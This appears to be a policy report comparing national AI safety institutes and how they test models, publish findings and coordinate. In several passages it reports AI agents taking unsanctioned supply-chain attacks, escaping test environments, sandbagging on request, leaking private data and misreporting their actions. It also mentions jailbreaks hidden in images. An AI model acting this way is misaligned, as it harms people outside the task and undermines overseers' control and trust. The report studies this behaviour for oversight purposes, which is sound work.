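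Safeguards protect against misuse by users. Alignment researchers study whether the model itself reliably behaves as intended, and "control" researchers study how people could supervise a model that doesn't. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, when testers told them to. As of December 2025, the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves or sandbag.

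Later findings were less reassuring. In September 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people then install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The directors' letter to Burnham in November, quoted by The Straits Times, said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

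In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A follow-up in October examined why the model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. By then the institute had changed the security of its testing environment, but it said more work remained. Any country that copies the British cyber tests takes on the same risk, and a small team may be less able to contain it than the institute was.

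The persuasion work concerns ordinary conversations with chatbots. The largest study, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested what makes a conversational model more persuasive on political issues, using more than 76,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, but also made its claims systematically less accurate. The study contributed to a question that developers have little commercial reason to study in public. The "security" label fits this work loosely, since political persuasion is close to the misinformation work named in the 2023 remit.

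### The US centre's mandate

The American institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre.

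According to NIST, the centre now has to help industry develop voluntary standards for the security of AI systems and make voluntary agreements with developers. It must also lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is expected to assess foreign systems and check them for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger) and signs of foreign influence. It is also supposed to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology there.

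The named risks do not include loss of control, and the last task has no British equivalent. A foreign institute that works with the centre deals with scientists, but also with a body that has orders to oppose some of the rules that the foreign institute's own government may be writing. Similarly, two of the centre's five focus areas in a March presentation by NIST (2026) concern increasing the adoption of American AI, at home or abroad.

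Although people had expected the centre to turn from safety to acceleration, it kept evaluating models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its work since June 2025 falls into three parts.

The centre specialises in standards because NIST has long experience of measurement. It drafted a guide to running automated benchmark tests, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the Network's members agreed on many of the guide's ideas. In October 2026 the centre worked with two security agencies on ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts without instruction during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as confirming that an agent is contained before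 letting it resume work. So the centre does some work on loss of control, although its mandate does not mention the risk.

The second part is testing American models. Agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI during the Biden administration give the centre access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre can therefore test extensively while publishing very little.

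It also works with private companies to develop tests. In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre. The benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%. More surprisingly, models often recognised that a question was risky and then answered it, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The British chemistry questions measure how much a model knows, so the two tests overlap less than their shared subject suggests.

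The centre's third activity is assessing Chinese models. It found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in September 2025, for example, and evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. In June a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praised this research for helping American businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The findings may well be right, and foreign governments can use them. But the centre chooses these models partly because they compete with American ones, so a government deciding between American and Chinese products should want a second opinion on both.

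### The order of June 2026 and the halt to publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave much of the testing of AI's hacking abilities to security agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified method for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

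NIST's only role in this process is as one of the offices that the lead agencies must consult. The order does not mention the centre or its publications. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order also does not define "covered frontier model" or provide new money, and its voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

The instruction to stop publishing seems to have come separately. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story from 9 June, reports that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The instruction very probably existed, although the story relies on unnamed people and no written instruction is public. A White House spokeswoman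 who commented for the story did not deny it, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported in July that the administration had stopped the assessments.

Some officials also complained that the order had told a new group to do work the centre was already doing. If they were right, the United States duplicated work within its own government. The security agencies can use classified information, which the centre cannot use in its unclassified tests. That is a reason to have a second team, but it does not justify silencing the centre.

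The centre did not stop publishing entirely, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the *Journal*'s story. In July the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and the guidance on incidents followed in October. All of these concern either Chinese models or general practice. The centre seems to have stopped publishing information about American frontier models, which is what most foreign governments would like to have.

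The centre's leadership was just as unsettled. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer also reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted foreign access to it in June, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Some people think the recent request that staff report informally to the White House could help, because it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

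### How the two compare

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards; research on alignment, control and persuasion | Voluntary standards; tests of security risks; assessments of foreign models |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and subject to American interference | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
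| Secrecy | Publishes results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks | Leads unclassified tests; other agencies handle the classified cyber benchmark |
| Publication since June 2026 | Continues, and covers American models | Chinese models and general guidance |

The British institute has had more visible effect on American products than the American centre. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered, and none that the American centre had found. The comparison may be unfair, since the American centre could be reporting flaws privately, but it is still the best public evidence of what each body finds. A new institute that wants to improve models should therefore study the British one.

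According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the September request that developers withhold new models from the UK institute came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. Within four months, the same White House office had reportedly restricted both what the American centre could publish and what the British institute could test. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the British interruption at 17 days. GPT-6 Astra was unaffected, because it was released shortly before the interruption and the institute had tested it before release. Even so, a third country that planned to rely on both institutes as independent sources would have found them less independent of each other than they look.

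Domestic politics has affected both bodies. British ministers changed the institute's name and remit in 2025 and its department in 2026. But it has worked under prime ministers from two parties, and the budget of October 2026 promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its closeness to the prime minister has so far helped it to be heard. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter of warning, which appeared the day he described its contents to MPs. A prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private. Much of the difference between the two bodies in 2026 came from who was in charge, and less of it from any legal protection that a new institute could copy.

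### Voluntary testing and the law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, criticised the voluntary arrangement in a report of 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group argues that the UK institute has built world-class technical capacity but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between finding a risk and preventing it. The group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to give access for testing, set conditions for a model's release, and intervene when someone identifies harm.

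The point about cooperation looked stronger within two months, when Anthropic left the institute out of the launch of Mythos 5.1. The point about enforcement is legally correct but less true in practice. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on defences, and Transformer describes it as feeding into regulatory regimes. Other parts of government can act on its findings, but no official is required to do so.

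The government defended its approach in September, after the news about Anthropic. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The GPT-6 Astra test shows that voluntary access can be valuable, but this approach doesn't help when a company refuses access.

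A power to compel access might not have helped in that case either. A British regulator could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have little leverage over one that Anthropic offered only to American organisations, particularly if the US government had asked Anthropic not to offer it abroad. Statutory powers would be more useful for models already on the British market, where a company that refused a test could lose sales.

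Britain has no such law. Labour promised in its election manifesto binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained in December 2025 that no bill had appeared. On 30 November 2026 Burnham promised to pass a cyber security bill that would toughen the rules for essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In his statement he did not mention a bill on testing AI models, but said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

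People who want more than this disagree about the institute's role. The LabourList article proposes making the institute the regulator, while the Ada Lovelace Institute and the MPs on the business committee want a separate one. Because access is no longer certain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute do more work that does not depend on it. For example, it could define what private firms must be able to do before they test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify the firms. They admit that this would go beyond the institute's present remit and need a political decision.

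The American debate is mainly about whether the centre should have a basis in law. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would give it one. The House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026) by a unanimous vote (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). In July it was still before Congress. Such a law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre, but a director could still lose the job in four days, and officials could still hold back a report, unless the law specifically addressed these things. A separate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain AI models to be tested before release, and a draft bill covers transparency and security testing for frontier models.

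### What the two bodies cover and what they leave out

A newcomer can expect these areas to be well covered:

- **Hacking by AI models.** Both bodies test for it, and so do the American security agencies.
- **Help with chemical and biological weapons.** The British experiments with non-experts are especially useful.
- **Jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards.** Most of the public findings are British.
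- **The abilities of Chinese open-weight models.** Both bodies have published on these since June 2026.

There is much less on the following:

- **Bias and fairness.** Britain removed them from its institute's focus in 2025, and the American centre's list of tasks does not include them.
- **Loss of control, on the American side.** The centre has helped to write guidance on it, but the UK institute does most of the published testing.
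- **Conditions in other countries.** The British institute has a test in five languages of whether chatbots admit to being AI, but neither body has a duty to check how safeguards work in, say, Swahili or Thai.
- **Tools for verification.** Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AI verification underdeveloped, along with ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done.

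## How the other institutes differ

The British and American institutes concentrate on what dangerous people could do with frontier models. Other institutes study, for example, whether a hospital's software reads a medical report correctly or whether a safeguard still works in Malay. The table compares nine bodies.

| Body | Risks covered | Object tested | Method | Legal power | Main users of results |
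|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Data leaks, wrong answers, failures in Asian languages | Mostly AI systems | Own tests; matching companies with private testers | None | Companies that deploy AI |
| Japan | Broad, including privacy and fairness | Mostly AI systems | Guides, open-source tools, coordination | None | Ministries and companies |
| South Korea | Data leaks by agents, attacks using images or sound | Models and agents | Own and joint tests | None | Policymakers and researchers |
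| Canada | Partly chosen by grant applicants | Varies by project | Research funding | None | Researchers and government |
| France | Security and reliability | Models and systems | Federation of existing agencies | None of its own | Government |
| EU AI Office | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models | Models | Evaluations, company documents, a code of practice | Can restrict sales and seek fines | Its own enforcement staff |
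| India | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | Little published | University projects | None | Government and developers |
| Kenya | Failures in local languages | Little published | Joint tests | None | Little published |
| China | Frontier and social risks | Mostly models | Coalition of existing organisations | None | Members and foreign counterparts |

Several of these entries are based on what an institute has announced, and an institute can announce a speciality and produce no results in it for years. A more useful test is whether the institute has made anything that would not exist without it.

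### Why Singapore tests complete AI systems

Three organisations do the work that outsiders tend to credit to Singapore's institute. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, handles policy and foreign partnerships, and works with the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University on the technical side. A non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation, runs testing programmes with companies.

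Most evaluation research is on models, but people use complete products. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that testers should therefore focus more on products.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer questions about late deliveries. The model has passed its developer's safety tests and reliably refuses to help with weapons or fraud. The shop gives the agent access to its order records and its correspondence with suppliers. A customer whose laptop is late asks who supplied it and what the shop paid, and the agent answers. The same answer would have been correct if the shop's purchasing manager had asked. It is a leak only because of who asked and what the shop's rules say, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

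The Singaporean and Korean institutes have tested this case. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 routine tasks, six designed by each institute. Each institute ran every task ten times per model. In Singapore's runs of the delivery task, two of the models completed the task every time but broke at least one data-handling rule in every run.

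The third model followed every data rule in all 60 of Singapore's runs of the six Singaporean tasks. On the six Korean tasks, which Singapore also ran, it was fully safe in only 33 of the 55 runs it finished. So the choice of model matters a great deal, but a company can't assume that a model that is safe in one product will be safe in another. The shop could fix its leak without changing the model, by keeping supplier prices out of the records the agent can read.

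The institutes scored correctness and safety separately because an incompetent agent can look safe. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. If an agent never reached the step a safety criterion covered, the testers left that criterion out of the score and counted how often this happened. In one set of Korea's runs, almost a fifth of the safety criteria did not apply to one model for this reason.

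Agents have also made this kind of mistake outside the laboratory. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit, without the seller's knowledge.

According to Singapore AISI, testing a system follows the same basic steps as testing a model but depends much more on context. The evaluator has to copy the product's environment, including its memory of earlier conversations and the tools it can use, and isolate the copy from live services so that mistakes do no damage. The test questions should resemble what real users ask. The logs matter as much as the final answer, because an agent can reach the right result by opening files it shouldn't have opened, or claim to have done something it didn't do.

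The hardest part may be deciding what counts as a pass. The institute suggests listing failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and otherwise comparing the product with its previous version or with a person doing the same job.

All this makes system tests hard to reuse. Every company that uses a model can learn something from its score on a standard test, but a bank can learn little from a test of another bank's chatbot. The institute lists comparing results across deployments as an unsolved problem.

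### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation applied this approach in February 2025 through the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. The AI Verify Foundation accepted only AI applications that were in use or intended for use, and required an outside firm to test the whole application.

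Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff and five for customers or the public. The deployers chose which risks to test. Most cared about accuracy, compliance with industry rules, and offensive or harmful content. A company that makes customer-service chatbots for Malaysian clients worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

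Standard test sets were little use for questions like these, and testers used them for only five applications. They simulated unusual situations for ten, wrote test data specific to the product for nine, and tried to attack seven of the applications. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most testers graded the answers with an "LLM judge", a second language model, and many had human experts check its grades.

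The test at Changi General Hospital shows how access to the inside of a product helps testers locate errors. The hospital's application reads a patient's medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends a schedule of follow-up checks. The testing firm, Softserve, began by comparing the final recommendation with a medical expert's. It then compared the extracted facts with those the expert had identified. It also used ordinary code to run the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and see what schedule they implied. The two added tests show whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the reports or from a later step.

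A general quality score for a summary could miss what matters here. The foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report, where a summary that gets only the number of polyps wrong may be useless to the doctor.

Most of the tests were small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot fails at random with the same probability in each conversation, a tester who sees no failures in 300 conversations can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean many failures a day for a popular chatbot.

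In a guest essay in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens once in 10,000 times. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing it, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Two of the testers in the pilot ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, so tests of that size are feasible for some products.

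IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which have good reasons to hide their faults. But it meant the pilot produced knowledge about how to test and almost none about how safe the 17 applications were. Letting deployers choose the risks also has a drawback, since a company will look first for faults that could hurt the company and may overlook harm to people who are not its customers, such as someone who loses a job offer because of a biased screening tool. One of the pilot's projects did test a recruitment tool for bias by sex and race, though the foundation notes that recruitment laws in many places already make this a concern.

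The pilot has led to more lasting work. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The same month, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* names the first five firms, which received accreditation in October: AIDX, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five brands had taken part in the pilot. The foundation accredits each firm for particular kinds of test. Accreditation lasts only one year because methods change quickly.

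IMDA also published a starter kit in October for companies that want to test AI agents, based partly on the institute's own tests.

This is the clearest case of a product that would not otherwise exist. Some of these companies would have tested their software anyway, but they would have had little reason to publish their methods, and no other institute has a comparable programme. It was more the work of IMDA and its foundation than of the institute itself. To copy it, a country would need an agency that companies already know and trust, and testing firms to pair with those companies.

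The programme does little to address the dangers that the UK institute focuses on. IMDA's chief executive said in October that testing single applications can't manage some risks, particularly cybersecurity risks from frontier AI. IMDA has set up a separate task force of more than 20 experts to work on them.

### Singapore's work on languages, social effects and models

The institute also concentrates on languages and cultures. Developers train and test models mainly in English, and a safeguard may fail when a user switches language mid-sentence. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, Lam Kwok Yan, who directs the Digital Trust Centre, says testers often make the mistake of checking cultural sensitivity and language ability at once, and then can't tell which caused a failure. Lam would first test whether the answers are culturally acceptable in a familiar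 language, and only then change the language.

Singapore's institute worked with Japan's on translating safety tests and led a joint test in ten languages with other members of the Network. Its red-teaming challenge found that generative AI applications had inadequate protection across languages, according to the summary on its page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

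Singapore AISI calls studies of AI's effects on society a key focus, but we found no published study by the institute on either of the two topics it names. These are emotional dependency, in which people come to rely on a chatbot for comfort or company, and cognitive offloading, in which they let it do thinking that they used to do themselves. The closest work is in the Sandbox, where AIDX tested a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people. Such a test can show whether the chatbot's answers are suitable, but not how months of using it affect a child. To learn that, researchers would have to follow users over time, ideally alongside a comparison group.

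Societal impact is therefore a declared speciality with no visible output so far. It still seems a good subject for a public body because, as with political persuasion, developers have little commercial reason to study it.

Singapore is also moving towards testing models. Digital development minister Josephine Teo wrote in October 2026 that the country has to go "further upstream" to understand what advanced models can do (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*). In June, the government had signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). It signed another with Anthropic on 14 October.

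The agreement with Anthropic involves a potential conflict of interest, because the Singaporean state will help to evaluate the products of a company in which it has invested heavily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February. Nothing suggests that GIC has any say over the tests, but the institute would do well to publish any unflattering results.

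### Japan as a coordinator

Japan's institute works mainly by getting other organisations to use the same methods. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in it, along with five related bodies, according to Japan AISI's overview of its structure and results, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026).

An institute with that many participants has to cover many topics. Japan AISI's annual report defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and counts psychological and economic harm as well as physical harm. This definition is much closer to the UK institute's original 2023 remit than to its current one.

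Japan AISI's main products are two guides and a piece of open-source software. One guide sets out what an evaluator should look for, and the other explains how to carry out red-teaming. The software, released with accompanying data, lets a company run evaluations based on the guides. *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a summary of Japan AISI's activities in the 2025 fiscal year, says that the institute tried red-teaming on a prototype AI system and then revised the red-teaming guide to give more detailed steps. The institute also extended the evaluation guide to "multimodal" AI, which handles images or sound as well as text.

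In Japan, organisations other than the AISI do most of the research. Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists projects at three national research institutes. The National Institute of Informatics is building a dataset for evaluating the safety of language models and running a large experiment with human evaluators. Another partner is working on ways to check a model's statements against information on the web.

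The guides and the software exist because of the institute. It can claim less credit for its partners' research, because national laboratories would probably have done some of it anyway. The guides are voluntary, so they make products safer only if companies follow them, and it is hard to tell how many Japanese companies do.

The Japanese institute's coordinating role suits its small staff. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 people there, including those who also hold posts elsewhere, and described the institute's budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. The office wanted to strengthen the institute so that Japan could lead in making international rules. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Her industry post may help the institute, which has to persuade companies to adopt its methods,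 but it would be awkward if the institute began to publish verdicts on particular companies.

### South Korea's tests of agents

South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. Like the UK institute, it runs its own technical tests, but its best published work concerns ordinary office tasks.

That work is the Korean half of the data-leak study. In one Korean task, an agent had to look up software vulnerabilities in a database, open tickets for them and write a summary report that outsiders could see. The database also held passwords, internal network addresses and details of how to exploit the flaws. Baek and colleagues found that all three models met at least 97% of the criteria for completing the task, but that only one run in ten was fully safe. In another task, the agent had to copy settings from a private software project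 to a public template without copying the secret keys. No model was fully safe in more than a tenth of those runs.

A third task involved the Korean resident registration number, which testers elsewhere might not think to include. Koreans use this number to identify themselves to the state and to many companies, so a leak is serious. The agent had to pass a customer's details to two business partners, each allowed to see only some of them, while withholding the number.

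The Korean testers built their software on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source platform, while Singapore used its own. South Korea could therefore work on new tasks instead of building a platform. Those tasks are a real contribution from the institute, although another country's testers could have written most of them.

The institute may be developing a second speciality in multimodal red-teaming, where an attacker might, for example, hide a forbidden request in a picture to get it past a filter that reads only text. In October 2026 it presented its work on this, policy research and model evaluation at its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The two-day workshop had 30 participants, so it is evidence of interest in the subject more than of an established programme.

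### Research funding in Canada and a federation in France

Canada and France each built an institute mostly out of organisations that they already had.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, written in 2024 before the safety institute opened, pointed out that Canada's proposed AI law took a similar approach to the EU's. It suggested giving the safety institute powers to make companies hand over models for testing and to block the release of dangerous ones. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the safety institute has neither power.

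Canada's institute works through research. It runs part of its programme through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gives grants to academics for projects they propose. The National Research Council, a federal body, carries out projects on the government's priorities.

Grants let an institute draw on experts who would never take a government job. Applicants may also notice risks that officials have overlooked. But a professor with a two-year project can't examine a model that came out last week, and the funder can't easily move the professor to another subject when the risks change. An institute that relied on grants alone would therefore have little to tell a minister during an emergency.

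Funders also have trouble showing what their money changed, since a good researcher might have found funding elsewhere. We found no work from the CIFAR programme that clearly would not exist without it. The Canadian institute's work with Singapore produced a more definite result, a test of whether LLM judges mark consistently across languages. This matters to anyone who uses an automated judge outside English, because a judge that is too lenient in one language will make a product look safer in that language than it is.

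France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) links four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE), and a government unit that analyses digital platforms.

Inria and LNE were already setting up a joint evaluation centre to develop new tests and hold regular evaluation campaigns, according to the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. INESIA added security specialists to that partnership.

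A federation like this can start quickly, and it avoids creating a fifth body to compete for the same few experts. LNE also has experience of measurement that most new institutes lack. But the members answer to different superiors, so an evaluation for INESIA is likely to wait when the cybersecurity agency has a major attack to deal with.

INESIA has published guidance on what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited, which Singapore AISI recommends to small teams. The subject is useful to most of the Network's members, but a guide is a modest output for an institute made up of four well-established organisations. We found no evaluation of a frontier model that INESIA carried out on its own.

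### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that can force a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which the office is part of, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

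When Anthropic left the UK institute out of the launch of Mythos 5.1, the institute could only ask again. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand a model's documentation, including how the developer trained and tested it, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The office's findings also go to officials who can act on them, which removes the gap the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised in Britain between discovering a risk and preventing it.

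The powers apply only to models on the European market, and nobody yet knows how the Commission will use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The office's clearest product so far is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers how developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce serious risks. Other institutes have published guidance on the same subject, but none of it is tied to a law.

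The Centre for Future Generations doubted in 2024 that one body could do both jobs. It pointed out that the office had gone more than 104 days after its launch without a chief scientist or a head for its safety unit, while the UK institute had recruited well-known researchers within its first 81 days. It suggested that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave research to a new scientific organisation, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A slow start is weak evidence of how the office works two years later, but the tension between holding frank talks with developers and having the power to fine them remains.

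### Kenya, India and China

For Kenya and India, the most pressing risks may come from AI systems that work badly for their people. A test of weapons knowledge in English would not reveal that a model gives farmers wrong advice in Kiswahili. Both countries also want AI to improve services where doctors, teachers and officials are scarce. That makes reliability more important, because a user with no doctor nearby has nobody to check a chatbot's advice. It also gives their governments a reason to look at missed benefits, such as when a model refuses harmless questions in a language it handles poorly.

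Kenya has taken part in the Network's joint tests, including one on agents, but has published almost nothing about an institute of its own. Kiswahili was one of the ten languages in the earlier joint test, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. Kenya's contribution could be valuable because translation software can produce test questions in Kiswahili, but it takes a fluent speaker to judge whether the questions sound natural or the answers are offensive. No test or guide published by Kenya alone was found.

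India's institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central body coordinates work at universities and other research organisations. Its themes have included bias, deepfake detection and privacy. The design resembles the Canadian model more than the British one, and it suits a country with strong technical universities spread over a large area. It also lets different universities work on different languages, which no single team could cover.

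The same joint test included Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India, although India is not on the Network's list of members. Testing of Indian languages has therefore begun partly outside India's institute. We found no evaluation under the institute's own name, so its speciality is still mostly a plan.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and policy institutes. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it is not an agency with its own government testers. Some of its members have close ties to the state, so it is not purely private.

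The association's members do the substantial work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The laboratory would probably have written it without the association, and no technical work by the association itself was found. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results with China would therefore do better to approach a particular laboratory rather than the association, after finding out which ministry that laboratory answers to.

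## When repeating another institute's work is useful

In July 2026 the UK institute and the US centre each published broadly similar results on how well the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could hack. Whether the second test wasted public money depends on what it could have shown that the first could not.

### Four ways to repeat a test

Suppose an institute asks a model 200 questions about dangerous pathogens and publishes the score. A second institute runs the same questions on the same version of the model, with the same software, and gets the same score. If the second institute only wanted a score to publish, it has duplicated the first one's work, because it has added almost nothing to what people knew or could do.

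If the second institute wants to check the score by replicating the test, it has to change something that could have hidden a mistake. It might write its own software, or ask its own biologists to mark the answers without seeing the original marks. A replication that agrees with the original can still be worth the money because officials can rely on the result more.

A new team can train by repeating a test that has a published result, because it can check its own result against the published one. If the team gets 40% where everyone else gets 60%, it has probably set something up wrong and can look for the mistake. This looks like duplication from the outside, and the public learns nothing about the model, but the country gains people who can run an evaluation.

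An institute can also adapt a test to local conditions, for example by translating the questions or asking about chemicals sold in its own country. The adapted test measures a risk that the original did not.

A team that tries to replicate a finding using the original software and marking scheme may only duplicate the earlier work.

### Benchmarks, new methods, translations and software

Rerunning a public benchmark can help an institute check that its own copy of a model works properly, even if the developer has already published a score. The US centre, then called CAISI, did this with GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran a compressed version on the centre's own servers. To check whether the compression or a configuration error had made the model worse, they reproduced the scores that Z.ai, the developer, had reported on a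 set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition.

Small details of the set-up can matter a lot. The centre's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Its scores on a well-known set of software repairs tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because their prompts, agent software and computing budgets differ. A team that has never reproduced a known score could easily blame a model for the team's own mistake. Still, reproducing known scores is preparation for testing, and an institute that published little else would mostly be duplicating the developers' work.

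Retesting a model with a new method can reveal what earlier tests missed. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US centre tested GLM-5.2 on its own unpublished benchmark, which could not have been in the model's training data, and found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

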